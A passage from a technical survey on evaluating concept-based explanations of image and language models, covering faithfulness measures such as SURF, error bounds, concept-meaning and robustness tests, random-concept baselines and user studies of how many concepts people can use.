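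Kumar and Ahuja raise three objections to both tests. First, the tests pass the rebuilt activations through the network's own last layer, a calculation that no user could do from the list of concepts. Second, this calculation doesn't use the weights shown to the user. Third, the tests cover only the true or predicted class, so an explanation can get every other class wrong without affecting the result.

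### Rebuilding the output from what the user sees

Their own measure, Surrogate Faithfulness (SURF), uses only the displayed concepts and weights. For class $i$, it multiplies the amount $p_{ik}$ of each concept by its weight $\alpha_{ik}$ and adds up the results:

$$\hat y_i = \sum_k \alpha_{ik}\, p_{ik}.$$

SURF then compares these rebuilt scores with the network's scores $y_i$ for all $C$ classes. After converting both into probabilities, $\hat q_i$ and $q_i$, it compares those as well. Averaged over the test images, the two errors are

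$$\text{score error} = \frac{1}{C}\sum_{i=1}^{C} |y_i - \hat y_i|, \qquad \text{probability error} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{C} |q_i - \hat q_i|.$$

In an invented example with three classes, a photograph has 1 unit of "stripes" and 0.5 units of "orange".

| Class | Weight of stripes | Weight of orange | Rebuilt score | Network's score | Rebuilt probability | Network's probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
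| Tiger | 1 | 2 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 0.55 | 0.84 |
| Zebra | 2 | −1 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| Cow | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.12 | 0.04 |

The network and the explanation both rank "tiger" first, so a test that checks only the top class would find no error. But the score error is $(1 + 0.5 + 0.5)/3 = 0.67$ and the probability error is 0.30. The explanation gives "zebra" a substantial probability, whereas the network gives it very little.

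Kumar and Ahuja use both the score error and the probability error because each has limitations. Adding 10 to every rebuilt score would leave the probabilities unchanged and would show up only in the score error. But scores have no fixed scale and vary between networks, so a score error of 0.67 is hard to judge. The probability error always lies between 0 and 1, but it mostly reflects the classes with the highest probabilities.

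Nobody knows the true faithfulness of a real explanation, so the researchers checked the measures on three artificial explanations of a ResNet-50 that classifies 101 kinds of object. The first is a perfect explanation built from the network's final layer, with one concept per class. The second replaces its weights with random numbers, and the third also replaces the concept directions with random numbers. The table gives the probability error, averaged over ten runs, for each measure's own method of rebuilding the output.

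| Explanation | ConceptSHAP's test | ICE's test | SURF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.865 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Random weights | 0.865 | 0.000 | 0.862 |
| Random weights and concepts | 0.125 | 0.882 | 0.883 |

ICE's test still gives a perfect result when the weights are random, because it never uses them. ConceptSHAP's test rates random concepts far above perfect ones, which Kumar and Ahuja take as a sign that its trained decoder, with about a million parameters, is unsuitable for measuring faithfulness. Only SURF ranks the three correctly. Kumar and Ahuja designed both this check and SURF, but any test of a weighted list should detect random weights.

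### How faithful are the existing methods?

Kumar and Ahuja then applied SURF to seven methods on the same object classifier, with five concepts per class. CDISCO finds concepts by singular value decomposition, and HU-MCD is a version of MCD that uses an image-segmentation model.

| Method | Probability error | Same top class as the network |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.195 | 99.2% |
| HU-MCD | 0.384 | 99.7% |
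| MCD | 0.426 | 99.4% |
| ICE | 0.628 | 98.9% |
| CRAFT | 0.878 | 90.6% |
| ConceptSHAP | 0.882 | 6.3% |
| CDISCO | 0.932 | 0.2% |

The first four methods score almost the same on top-class agreement, but their probability errors differ by a factor of three. CRAFT, ConceptSHAP and CDISCO did about as badly as the random explanation in the earlier check.

The ranking changes with the task. When a network predicted attributes of faces in CelebA, MCD had a lower score error than the sparse autoencoder (2.83 against 3.16). When another network estimated people's ages, the autoencoder's explanations differed from the network's estimates by 3.67 years on average. Kumar and Ahuja report in their appendix that the network's estimates differed from the true ages by 5.14 years.

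Some of the poor results may come from how the researchers used the methods. ICE and CRAFT find the concepts for "tiger" only in tiger photographs, but SURF applies them to photographs of every class. A user who only wants to know why the network chose "tiger" may not care about a wrong score for "accordion". CRAFT's weights come from a sensitivity analysis and were not designed to be used as multipliers, so part of its error may come from their scale. For ConceptSHAP, the researchers found 100 concepts and kept the five most important for each class, which discards much of what made the full set complete. Even so, a user who sees only five concepts and their weights cannot correct for these problems.

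Adding concepts does not reliably make an explanation more faithful. MCD and HU-MCD became steadily more faithful up to a point, the sparse autoencoder improved at first and then fluctuated, and the other methods barely improved or got worse. HU-MCD was more faithful than MCD only when both had few concepts, although HU-MCD had generally seemed more faithful in an earlier deletion test.

SURF applies only to the last layer, where the network just multiplies activations by weights and adds them up. The computation that follows an earlier layer is non-linear, so a weighted sum couldn't reproduce it even if the concepts were perfect.

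### Bounds that hold at any layer

For earlier layers, and for sparse autoencoders in general, researchers usually report how well the activations survive reconstruction. Kumar and Ahuja object that nobody can tell from such a number how much the predictions change. In September 2026, Kůr and colleagues proved a partial answer. They define three errors as root mean squares over the inputs:

$$
\begin{aligned}
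\text{reconstruction error:}\quad & \text{RE} = \sqrt{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h(x) - D(E(h(x))) \rVert^2}, \\
\text{fidelity error:}\quad & \text{FE} = \sqrt{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert f(x) - f_A(x) \rVert^2}, \\
\text{completeness error:}\quad & \text{MCE} = \inf_{\eta} \sqrt{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert f(x) - \eta(E(h(x))) \rVert^2}.
\end{aligned}
$$

In the last line, $\eta$ can be any function that turns concept values into predictions, and $\inf$ stands for the lowest error that such functions can approach. The result is

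$$\text{MCE} \;\le\; \text{FE} \;\le\; L \cdot \text{RE}.$$

The left inequality holds because $\eta$ can be the function that decodes the concepts and then applies $g$, so the best $\eta$ does at least as well as that function. The right inequality holds because $g$ can magnify a change in the activations by a factor of at most $L$. If $L$ is 2 and the reconstruction error is 0.3, the fidelity error is at most 0.6.

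The guarantee is loose. On a ResNet-50, the actual fidelity error was about a quarter of the bound just before the final layer and about a tenth one step earlier, mainly because the reconstruction errors lay in directions that hardly affect the prediction. The inequality also can't be used to show that an explanation is bad. If the class score depends only on the first of three channels, rebuilding the activations $(3,4,1)$ as $(3,0,0)$ gives a poor reconstruction but a fidelity error of zero. Completeness and fidelity were much closer. Replacing the decoder and $g$ with the best predictor the researchers could fit reduced the error by at most about 9%.

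For the weights, Kůr and colleagues add a term that measures the difference between the sum of the concepts' contributions and the prediction of $f_A$. This term is zero when everything after the encoder is linear apart from a constant. With a non-linear decoder, their bound was hundreds to thousands of times the actual error, which is too loose to be useful in practice.

None of these errors can single out one explanation, as the two exact factorisations of one table showed earlier. SURF has the same limitation. In the three-class example, the tiger score is "stripes" plus twice "orange". The concepts "stripes plus orange", with a weight of 1.5, and "stripes minus orange", with a weight of −0.5, give the same score for every photograph and therefore the same error. A low error makes an explanation an acceptable alternative, but users need other grounds for choosing among the acceptable ones.

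### Do the concepts match their names?

Faithfulness tests treat a concept as a set of numbers, and Kůr and colleagues say that its meaning must be evaluated separately. The usual measure, concept accuracy, can make a model look better than it is. If a concept is present in 4% of photographs, a model that always answers "no" is 96% accurate.

Alshami and colleagues therefore add other tests. One uses artificial pictures of birds with a single attribute changed from what is normal for the species. CBMs with concept accuracies of mostly 95 to 96% on ordinary CUB photographs detected the new attribute in only 28 to 34% of these pictures, which is worse than chance. They detected that the old one was missing in 50 to 61%. The models had apparently memorised which attributes go with each species.

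Another test measures how much of a concept's heatmap falls on the right part of the image. On CUB, the share for a standard CBM was 28% with one heatmap method and 65% with another, so the result depends partly on the method. Shares were much lower on image collections with smaller parts. Some of this drop is unavoidable, because a heatmap spread evenly over an image puts 5% of its weight on a part that covers 5% of the area.

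For discovered concepts, which have no labels, Alshami and colleagues tried two tests of whether a concept has a single meaning. Both use the 15 image regions that activate the concept most. In the first, a vision-language model describes the regions, and varied descriptions suggest several meanings. The second groups the regions by visual similarity and checks for separate clusters, which would also suggest several meanings. In the first test, concepts from all the methods seemed to mix several meanings, while in the second, most seemed to have only one. The researchers trust the clustering test more because its results agree with earlier studies in which people judged the concepts.

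Labels can be wrong too. *Hide and Seek* (2026) examined the concepts that its image encoder recognised worst in Broden, a standard collection of labelled concepts, and found that the labels were at fault. It dropped 27 concepts, including "beak", "clock" and "mouth", and kept 143. It examined only the worst-recognised concepts, so the labels for the rest may also contain errors.

In language models, a concept may have several possible values, and a method may find only some of them. *MAxBench* (2026) samples points from the part of the activation space that a method assigns to a concept, inserts them into the model, and scores the resulting text. The scores measure whether that part covers the whole concept and nothing else. In this benchmark, "completeness" means covering the whole concept, not recovering a network's predictions.

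Mollapour, Dehghani and colleagues (2026), in *ConceptSMILE*, audit each concept separately. They took 40 photographs of the retina, divided each into about seven regions, and blacked out 50 different combinations of regions per photograph. They recorded how this changed the values that two systems gave for lesions, blood vessels and the optic disc. One system, MedSAM, outlines structures in medical images, and the other is a vision-language model that answers questions about the picture. The audit has five measures:

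- *Attribution accuracy* is whether the regions that influence a concept's value are the ones that show the concept.
- *Fidelity* is how well a separate model predicts the changes from the list of blacked-out regions. For changes $\Delta_k$, predictions $\hat\Delta_k$ and weights $w_k$ that favour lightly altered pictures, it is $1 - \sum_k w_k(\Delta_k - \hat\Delta_k)^2 / \sum_k w_k(\Delta_k - \bar\Delta)^2$, where $\bar\Delta$ is the weighted average change.
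- *Faithfulness* is the correlation between how strongly the blacking-out affects the concept's own regions and how much its value changes.
- *Stability* is the overlap $|A \cap B| / |A \cup B|$ between the explanation of the original picture, $A$, and the explanation after someone adds a date or a logo, $B$.
- *Consistency* is how little the importance scores vary when the audit is repeated.

Neither system was consistently better. MedSAM had higher unweighted fidelity than the vision-language model (0.85 versus 0.51). For blood vessels, the vision-language model had faithfulness correlations of 0.58 to 0.71, which were significant in all four image collections, while most of MedSAM's correlations were not significant. Adding a date to the images barely changed MedSAM's explanations for the optic disc, but adding a logo reduced the overlap to 0.45 in one collection.

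These figures come from ten photographs per collection, and blacking out a seventh of a retina has the same faults as other deletion tests. The fidelity of 0.85 measures how well the auditors' own model fits, not whether MedSAM is right. Neither system made a diagnosis, so the audit tests how concepts depend on the picture but not how a diagnosis depends on them.

### Do explanations survive damaged images?

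An explanation that is accurate on clean photographs may not be accurate in real use. *Concept Bottleneck Models in the Wild* (Zhang, Prasse and colleagues, 2026) tested three CBMs on images from ImageNet, a large photograph collection, with added noise, blur and similar damage. When the damage was most severe, the most active concept changed in 82 to 91% of images on average, and label accuracy fell from between 70 and 75% to between 27 and 35%.

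A new top concept isn't necessarily an error in the explanation, because a faithful explanation should change when the prediction does. These models also have thousands of concepts, many with nearly equal values, so small shifts can reorder them. The danger is that users get a normal-looking explanation with no warning. In one model, the overall size of the concept values changed by less than 0.1%, so a monitor that tracked only size would have missed the damage. Removing the concepts that shifted most and retraining the last layer raised accuracy on moderately damaged ImageNet images by 0.7 to 1.3 percentage points.

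Predicting through concepts does not by itself make the label more robust. *Interpretable but Fragile?* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) used an image generator to switch concepts on and off in pictures of birds, and compared a post-hoc CBM with an ordinary classifier. The CBM changed its label more often at every setting, but the difference was statistically significant only when five of the 15 concepts changed. On a simpler dataset with ten classes, switching concepts had almost no effect on either model.

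Testing only the predicted labels can also miss an attack on the explanation. Sinha and Zhang describe attacks that remove a concept from a model's output, add one, or do both, while the label stays the same.

### Checking explanations against other good models

Researchers can use the Rashomon set to test explanations without knowing the true explanation. Spieker, Betten and Gotlieb (2026), in *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set*, trained 85 models on a table of house prices and 85 on a table of wine ratings. For each table, they kept the models whose error was within 15% of the best, which left 16 for houses and 27 for wine. They explained each model with SHAP and with LIME, which fits a simple model around one input, and then changed features slightly to see whether the predictions behaved as the explanations implied.

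| What should happen | How often it failed |
|---|---|
| Changing the top feature moves the prediction more than changing the bottom one | 6% (houses), 20–26% (wine) |
| If two models share a top feature, changing it moves both predictions in the same direction | 1–2% (houses), 14% (wine) |
| If two models have different top features, each model is more sensitive to its own | 72–76% (houses), 66% (wine, SHAP only) |
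| Changing a feature with almost no weight has almost no effect | 26–33% of such features |
| The top two features affect the prediction in proportion to their weights | 33–51% (houses), 69–70% (wine) |

The third row matters most for alternative explanations. When two good models had different top features, their behaviour usually didn't confirm the difference, and Spieker and colleagues suspect such differences often come from the explanation method. The evidence is limited because the models disagreed in at most 12% of comparisons. LIME gave practically every wine model the same top feature, which could mean that one feature dominates or that LIME misses differences between the models.

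The result also depends on what "more sensitive to its own" means, which the paper words in two ways. For example, model A's prediction might move by 3 when stripes change and by 2 when the jungle changes, while model B's moves by 0.5 and 1. Each model responds most to its own top feature, so both explanations are right. But if the test requires B to respond to the jungle more than A does, the pair fails because A reacts more strongly to both features. Comparing the two sensitivities within each model avoids this problem. The study used tabular data, but the same check would work on a group of CBMs, where a researcher can change "stripes" or "jungle" directly and see which labels change.

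## What should these methods be compared against?

A score for accuracy or diversity means little on its own. If a CBM recognises 59% of birds, that could be good or poor, depending on how well the same network does without concepts and with meaningless ones. Researchers therefore compare a new method with other methods, often called baselines, and each comparison tests something different.

| Comparison | What the difference measures |
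|---|---|
| The same network without a bottleneck | The cost of predicting through concepts |
| The same model with human concept labels | The cost of automating the labels |
| Random words, random directions or shuffled labels | Whether the meanings of the concepts matter |
| Ordinary training repeated with new seeds | Whether a diversity method adds variety |
| Deleting a concept by hand, or retraining without it | Whether computing alternatives in advance helps |

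### The cost of a bottleneck

Aysel, Cai and Prugel-Bennett rebuilt post-hoc CBMs on CUB for their 2025 benchmark. They started from a ResNet-18 already trained to classify the birds and used 112 attributes as concepts. The original network was right 75.4% of the time and the best CBM 59.1%, so using concepts lowered accuracy by about 16 percentage points. The size of the drop depends heavily on tuning. With 100 positive and 100 negative pictures per concept, CBM accuracy ranged from 41.5% to 59.1%, depending on one setting of the classifier that finds the concept vectors. With 50 of each, it never exceeded 34.1%.

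The researchers then ranked each photograph's concepts by their contribution to the prediction, which is the concept's value times its weight. The top concept was present in only 49.3% of the test photographs, and in 55.4% of those the model classified correctly. These figures may overstate the problem. The absence of a white throat is good evidence for an American redstart, and if "white throat" has a negative value and a negative weight, its contribution is positive. The benchmark would count this as an error because the photograph shows no white throat.

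A further test checked whether a concept's heatmap covered the right part of the bird. For the top concept, the brightest twelfth of the heatmap contained the centre of that part 13.3% of the time, and the brightest half contained it 59.0% of the time. Randomly placed regions of the same sizes would contain a given point about 8% and 50% of the time, so the heatmaps did only slightly better than chance.

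The benchmark includes no other concept method. Aysel and colleagues expect an ordinary CBM with labels for every image to do better, but without that comparison, the results can't show how much of the problem comes from post-hoc CBMs and how much from the 112 concepts.

### DiConStruct and joint CBMs

Moreira and colleagues used a fuller set of comparisons for DiConStruct, their explainer that imitates a classifier through a causal graph of concepts. They compared it with a joint CBM trained on the task itself, a joint CBM trained to imitate the classifier, and a network trained to imitate the classifier without concepts. They did this for two classifiers, one that detects warblers in CUB photographs and one that detects fraud in online purchases.

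In the table, "cases found" is the share of warblers or frauds that a model detects when it wrongly flags 5% of the other inputs. Fidelity is 100% minus the average difference between the explainer's predicted probability and the classifier's.

| Model | Warblers: cases found | Warblers: fidelity | Fraud: cases found | Fraud: fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 79.1% | – | 63.4% | – |
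| Joint CBM | 67.3% | – | 47.5% | – |
| Joint CBM that imitates the classifier | As original | 93.9% | As original | 96.2% |
| DiConStruct, same weights for every input | As original | 94.3% | As original | 96.6% |
| DiConStruct, weights that vary by input | As original | 98.8% | As original | 99.3% |
| Imitating network without concepts | – | 96.3% | – | 97.9% |

DiConStruct seems to beat the joint CBM by 12 and 16 percentage points on the two tasks, but any explainer that leaves the predictions to the original classifier has this advantage, including the CBM trained to imitate it. The gap also isn't a clean measure of how much using concepts reduces performance. On the validation photographs, the joint CBM found slightly more warblers than the classifier (79.3% against 77.9%). In the fraud test, the classifier seems to have learned from all 4.8 million training transactions and the CBM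 from only 460,000.

The imitating CBM is the fairer comparison. DiConStruct with fixed weights was at most half a percentage point more faithful, which is within the variation between runs. The version with varying weights did much better, and also surpassed the network with no concept restrictions. Moreira and colleagues attribute its advantage to receiving the classifier's score as an input. Giving the CBM the same input would show whether the causal graph contributes anything. DiConStruct also had more chances to do well, because the researchers tried 50 settings for each of four graphs and reported the best graph, but tried only 50 settings for each CBM. Concept accuracy was similar for all the concept models, at about 75% for birds and 82% for fraud.

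### Human and automatic labels

To measure how automating the labels affects accuracy, researchers have to change only the labels. Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023) came close in *Learning Concise and Descriptive Attributes for Visual Recognition*, using the 312 attributes of CUB. A linear classifier reached 47.4% accuracy with the human yes-or-no labels and 52.6% with CLIP's scores for the same attributes. CLIP's fractional scores can carry hidden information about the species, so the higher accuracy doesn't show that CLIP describes birds better than people do.

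Their most striking comparison is less fair. With 32 attributes, the human labels gave 9.8% and the researchers' own method gave 60.3%. But their method searched GPT-3's suggestions to find attributes that distinguish the species, while the researchers chose the human attributes by how confidently people had assigned them, which probably favours features that most birds share.

In *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?*, Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025) tested three automated designs, including LaBo and label-free CBMs, with the same concept list that human annotators had used. They found the automatic labels could differ considerably from the human ones, and that models often predicted the right class from poor concepts.

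They also use human labels to measure leakage. They sort the $k$ concepts by how strongly the true values correlate with the class, weakest first. For every $\ell$ from 1 to $k$, they train one classifier on the true values of the first $\ell$ concepts and another on the predicted values. If the classifiers' F1 scores are $T_\ell$ and $P_\ell$, leakage is

$$\text{LEAK} = \frac{\sum_{\ell} \max(P_\ell - T_\ell,\, 0)}{\sum_{\ell} (1 - T_\ell)}.$$

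Suppose two concepts have true scores of 0.2 and 0.8 and predicted scores of 0.6 and 0.8. Leakage is then $0.4/(0.8+0.2) = 0.4$. The first concept is only weakly related and should have been almost useless, so its high predicted score is a sign of hidden information.

### Random words

If meaningless concepts work as well as meaningful ones, the names in an explanation don't account for the model's accuracy. Roth, Kim and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Waffling around for Performance* using CLIP, which can classify a photograph by comparing it with phrases such as "a photo of a waffle". An earlier method had improved CLIP's accuracy by adding GPT-3 descriptions, such as "which has a round shape", and averaging over several of them. Roth and colleagues replaced these descriptions with random words and characters, such as "foot loud". Average accuracy over eight datasets was 57.3% with no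 descriptions, 58.56% with GPT-3's and 58.57% with random text. This suggests that the descriptions' meaning added little, but every phrase still contained the class name, so the result doesn't show that a model could classify images accurately using meaningless concepts alone.

Yan and colleagues removed the class names and made random phrases from one to five English words, using CLIP's scores for them as concepts. With 512 phrases, these classified the CUB birds as well as GPT-3's attributes did. With 256 they were still nearly as good, but with 64 their accuracy dropped sharply. Phrases that combined random colours with "wings" did worse than random words in large numbers and better in small ones. The meaning of the concepts therefore matters when a model has few of them, but a model with many can be accurate even if they are meaningless.

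### Random directions

Srivastava, Yan and Weng (2024), in *VLG-CBM*, explain this mathematically. Suppose a network's activations are two numbers, $z_1$ and $z_2$, and its tiger score is $3z_1 + z_2$. Take two arbitrary "concepts", $q_1 = z_1 + z_2$ and $q_2 = z_1 - z_2$. The tiger score equals $2q_1 + q_2$, so a label predictor can recover it exactly, although neither concept means anything. In general, if a linear classifier has weights $w$ on $d$ activations, $k$ random directions can reproduce its score with an expected squared error of at most

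$$\lambda_{\max}\left(1 - \frac{k}{d}\right)\lVert w \rVert^2 \quad \text{for } k < d,$$

where $\lambda_{\max}$ is the largest variance of the activations in any direction. The error is zero once $k$ reaches $d$.

The researchers therefore limit the number of effective concepts, which is the average number of non-zero weights per class. Their model, VLG-CBM, uses an object detector to check which concepts proposed by a language model appear in each training image. They compared it with other designs and with an untrained concept layer, allowing each five effective concepts. They call Yan and colleagues' method LM4CV.

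| Concepts | CUB, ResNet-18 | CUB, CLIP | CIFAR-10, CLIP | ImageNet, CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 68.9% | 25.4% | 67.6% | 18.0% |
| Label-free CBM | 53.5% | 31.4% | 84.1% | 52.9% |
| LaBo | – | 42.0% | 78.7% | 24.3% |
| LM4CV | – | 3.6% | 53.7% | 3.8% |
| VLG-CBM | 75.8% | 60.4% | 88.6% | 59.7% |

With ResNet-18, random concepts beat the label-free CBM by 15 percentage points. If that network had already learned to separate the species, as the one in the post-hoc benchmark had, many directions in its activations would be informative. Training could also choose the most useful of 512 random directions for each species. Limiting the number of effective concepts therefore doesn't always prevent leakage, although Srivastava and colleagues recommend it for this. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (2026) uses a generalised version of this limit.

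The post-hoc benchmark lacks this control. Its CBM reached 59.1% accuracy with 112 named concepts, and testing 112 random directions on the same network would show how much of that accuracy depends on the names.

*Eliminating Information Leakage in Hard Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) uses random concepts as a worst case. Its test removes the most important concepts from each model. Accuracy should fall quickly if the model depends on the concepts' meanings, and it fell most slowly for the model with random concepts. But accuracy would also fall slowly for a model with many overlapping, meaningful concepts, so a slow decline doesn't necessarily indicate leakage.

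The shuffled-label test described earlier is a more direct check. In *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models*, a label-free CBM reached 65.3% on CIFAR-100 after training on shuffled labels, compared with 64.8% on the correct ones. A CBM that passed on only yes-or-no values fell to 1%, which is chance. The test required switching off a filter that would normally have caught the shuffled model by discarding every concept, but passing the filter doesn't show that a model relies on what its concepts mean.

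### Random features in sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders need a similar control. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) trained them on the language model Gemma 2 2B while holding some directions at or near their random starting values. One control fixed the directions that rebuild the activations, and another fixed those that detect features. A looser control let the rebuilding directions move but kept their cosine similarity to their starting directions at 0.8 or more.

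| Test | Fully trained | Rebuilding directions nearly fixed | Rebuilding directions fixed | Detecting directions fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variation in the activations reproduced | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Accuracy of feature descriptions | 0.90 | 0.88 | – | – |
| Accuracy of a single feature at detecting a concept | 0.70 | – | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Changing one fact without affecting others | 0.72–0.74 | Up to 0.78 | 0.57–0.62 | 0.63 |

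Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the usual tests can't show that an autoencoder has learned meaningful features. But the results closest to those of trained autoencoders mostly come from the looser control, whose "nearly fixed" directions can turn by up to 37 degrees (a cosine of 0.8). In Gemma's 2,304-dimensional activations, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. Turning a random direction 37 degrees towards a real feature would raise its cosine with that feature to about 0.6, so the "nearly fixed" directions could still learn a great deal. Truly fixed directions did clearly worse than trained ones at reconstruction and editing, and matched them only at detecting single concepts, where having 73,728 features to choose from makes a chance match likely.

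The researchers' tests on artificial data give stronger evidence. They created activations from 3,200 known features, whose frequencies varied widely, and trained four types of autoencoder on them. All four reproduced about 71% of the variation in the activations, but TopK recovered only 43% of the features and the other three recovered 7 to 9%.

Simple linear methods are another useful baseline. A researcher can train a linear classifier directly on the activations to detect a known concept, or use PCA to reconstruct the activations. Korznikov and colleagues cite two 2025 studies in which sparse autoencoders underperformed on practical tasks.

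### New seeds and simple edits

A method that trains networks to differ should produce more variety than ordinary training with different seeds. Rashomon CBMs produced more distinct concepts than this baseline, but the comparison used equal numbers of networks, not equal computing time. On AwA2, joint training took about five times as long as training the same number of networks separately. In that time, a developer could train about 50 networks from different seeds and keep the ten that differ most among the accurate ones. Comparing against those ten would be a harder test of the diversity term.

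Proto-RSet, which computes its alternatives in advance, should be compared with two ways of removing a prototype that take less computation. Setting the prototype's weight to zero shows what happens if the rest of the model doesn't adjust, and retraining the last layer shows whether the advance computation is worthwhile. In the trial with coloured squares described earlier, only retraining matched Proto-RSet's accuracy, so the advance computation mainly saved time compared with retraining.

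### Concept methods as comparison methods

Newer papers also compare their methods with older concept methods. Poeta and colleagues classify methods by whether they use concepts during training, what kind of concept they use and what kind of explanation they give. A comparison across these categories changes several things at once, so the most informative baseline is usually a method with the same purpose. That baseline is TCAV for methods that test concepts a person has named, and ACE or ICE, run with the same layer, images and number of concepts, for methods that discover concepts in a trained network.

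For prediction, a new method should be compared with a joint CBM if human labels exist, a post-hoc CBM if the aim is to convert a trained network, and a label-free CBM if a language model supplies the concepts. *Flexible Concept Bottleneck Model* (2025) follows this approach by reusing the label-free CBM's concepts in its main experiments and testing concept lists from newer language models separately. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) adds a penalty on surplus information to several kinds of CBM, including joint and independent ones, and reports higher accuracy and less leakage for all of them. Because the gain appears in so many designs, it is unlikely to come from one weak baseline.

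A competing method can also look strong because it bypasses its concepts, as ECBM did in the leakage test in *Measuring What Matters*. A CIFAR-100 result in *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* fits this explanation. ECBM started at 37.6% accuracy but averaged 33.3% as the researchers corrected its concepts.

### Conditions for a fair comparison

Every method should use the same backbone. On CUB, changing the backbone raised the accuracy of random concepts from 25.4% to 68.9%. That increase is larger than the gap between random concepts and VLG-CBM on either backbone. The methods should also use the same concept list, unless a method's purpose is to produce a better list.

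Matching the number of concepts is harder, because researchers count them differently. Yan and colleagues' method, LM4CV, reached 60.3% accuracy on CUB with 32 attributes in their own test but 3.6% in Srivastava and colleagues' test, far below the score for random concepts. The two tests used different CLIP versions, but the gap is probably due mainly to how concepts were counted. In LM4CV every class uses every concept, so a limit of five per class left it with five concepts for all 200 species, while VLG-CBM could choose a different five for each species. Reporting both the total number of concepts and the number per class would make this difference clear.

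Any extra training step counts as tuning effort. The latent-class CBM uses an additional loss to train its label predictor on true concept values. On CIFAR-10, its average accuracy during corrections was 84.5%, compared with 83.0% for a stochastic CBM, which also models how concepts depend on each other. Adding the same loss to the stochastic CBM raised its accuracy to 84.0%. Without the loss, the latent-class CBM scored 82.7%, slightly below the stochastic CBM's 83.0%. Most of the advantage therefore came from the loss rather than the latent classes.

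Papers should also report computing time, since methods with similar accuracy can differ greatly in speed. With 100 concepts, the latent-class model took 1.1 milliseconds to update 512 predictions after a correction, while the stochastic CBM took 673 milliseconds.

When the goal is diversity, each method should return the same number of alternatives, all meeting the same accuracy standard. In an invented example, three methods each produce ten networks. Methods A and B use a diversity term at three strengths, and the third method is ordinary training with new seeds. Each cell gives the lowest accuracy among the networks, followed by their diversity, which is 1 minus the average similarity of their Shapley values.

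| Method | Weak diversity term | Medium | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95%, 0.20 | 92%, 0.50 | 88%, 0.80 |
| B | 95%, 0.35 | 94%, 0.55 | 91%, 0.65 |
| New seeds | 95%, 0.30 (no diversity term) | – | – |

Ranked by highest diversity, A comes first with 0.80, followed by B with 0.65 and new seeds with 0.30. But if every network must be at least 94% accurate, B comes first with 0.55, followed by new seeds with 0.30 and A with 0.20. A plot of diversity against accuracy shows both rankings. B's points lie above A's wherever accuracy is over 90%, and A is the better choice only for a user who would accept 88% accuracy. Moreira and colleagues draw a similar plot of fidelity against concept accuracy and mark the explainers that no other explainer beats on both measures.

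## Do people gain from being offered several explanations?

A diversity score can show that a set of explanations varies, but not that the variety benefits anyone. Experiments with people are rare in this field. Delaney, Pakrashi and colleagues (2023) reported that there were more than 100 methods for generating counterfactuals and that researchers had tested only about 7% of them on users.

### The case for a choice

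An expert who sees only one explanation and finds it meaningless has to reject the model too, even if it is accurate. An expert who sees explanations from several equally accurate models can choose one that makes more sense. Comparing explanations can also reveal a cue that nobody suspected. If one of ten equally accurate tiger classifiers gives "jungle" a large weight, the background probably predicts the label in the data, and the developers should test all ten on photographs from zoos.

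A set of explanations also shows which conclusions hold for every good model. In the earlier example of 100 photographs, every model with a perfect score gave stripes a weight above 0.5, so stripes count for more than the jungle in all of them. The conclusion that the jungle counts for nothing holds for only one.

Laugel and colleagues add that designers rarely know what a user needs, and that the qualities of a good counterfactual often conflict. For example, the smallest change that alters the prediction may produce an unrealistic input. A program that returns only one counterfactual makes this trade-off for users, usually without telling them. The paper also cites research on medical teaching, in which students given a single analogy for a complex idea were at high risk of misunderstanding it. This supports offering several explanations only indirectly, because a teacher's analogies all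 describe the same subject, while explanations of different models can contradict each other.

### How many concepts can people use?

*Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2023) tested how well people can use even one list of concepts. For each of ten photographs of places, 125 people recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk tried to work out which of four classes a network had predicted. Three groups marked which concepts on a list of 8, 16 or 32 were present, and the explanation turned their marks into a score for each class. A fourth group saw example images for the classes instead of concepts.

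| | 8 concepts | 16 concepts | 32 concepts | Example images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median time per photograph | 17.4 s | 27.5 s | 46.2 s | 11.6 s |
| Share of the concepts present that people recognised | 71.7% | 61.0% | 56.8% | – |
| Network's prediction identified | 64.8% | 63.2% | 63.6% | 60.0% |

For the concept groups, the last row shows how often the participants' marks gave the highest score to the right class. The researchers had picked photographs for which correct marks would always give the right class the highest score. The explanations were therefore accurate for every photograph, and the whole shortfall from 100% comes from people's mistakes about the concepts. The lead of about five points over example images means little, because its standard error would be about seven points if the groups had about 30 people each.

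Ramaswamy and colleagues also showed participants how accuracy varied with the number of concepts, then asked how many they preferred. Of the participants, 82% preferred 8, 16 or 32 concepts, and only 6% preferred 64. The researchers recommend a limit of 32, but the support for this figure comes mainly from these stated preferences. Participants already recognised fewer concepts when given 16 than when given 8, and no group worked with more than 32.

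Offering alternatives adds to this effort. Three explanations with eight different concepts each require 24 judgements per photograph, before the user has compared anything.

### Alternatives that come from the example images

Some alternative explanations reveal nothing new about the network. Ramaswamy and colleagues explained one scene classifier twice, using labelled images from two collections, ADE20k and Pascal. The main concepts for "hockey arena" included "grandstand", "goal" and "ice rink" with ADE20k, but were "plaything" and "road" with Pascal. For "corn field", the explanation based on Pascal gave "dog" a large weight, while the one based on ADE20k did not. Dogs appear in 12.0% of the Pascal images but only 0.5% of the ADE20k images.

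Other methods were just as sensitive to the choice of collection. When the researchers labelled 123 neurons with each collection, 60 received very different labels. They also used each collection to compute concept activation vectors for 32 concepts. The two vectors for a concept usually both detected it well, but their cosine similarity averaged only about 0.08.

Both explanations describe the same network, so a user who prefers "ice rink" to "road" has not chosen a better network. The researchers recommend using example images that resemble the network's training data, which gives a reason to discard one of the explanations without relying on anyone's preference.

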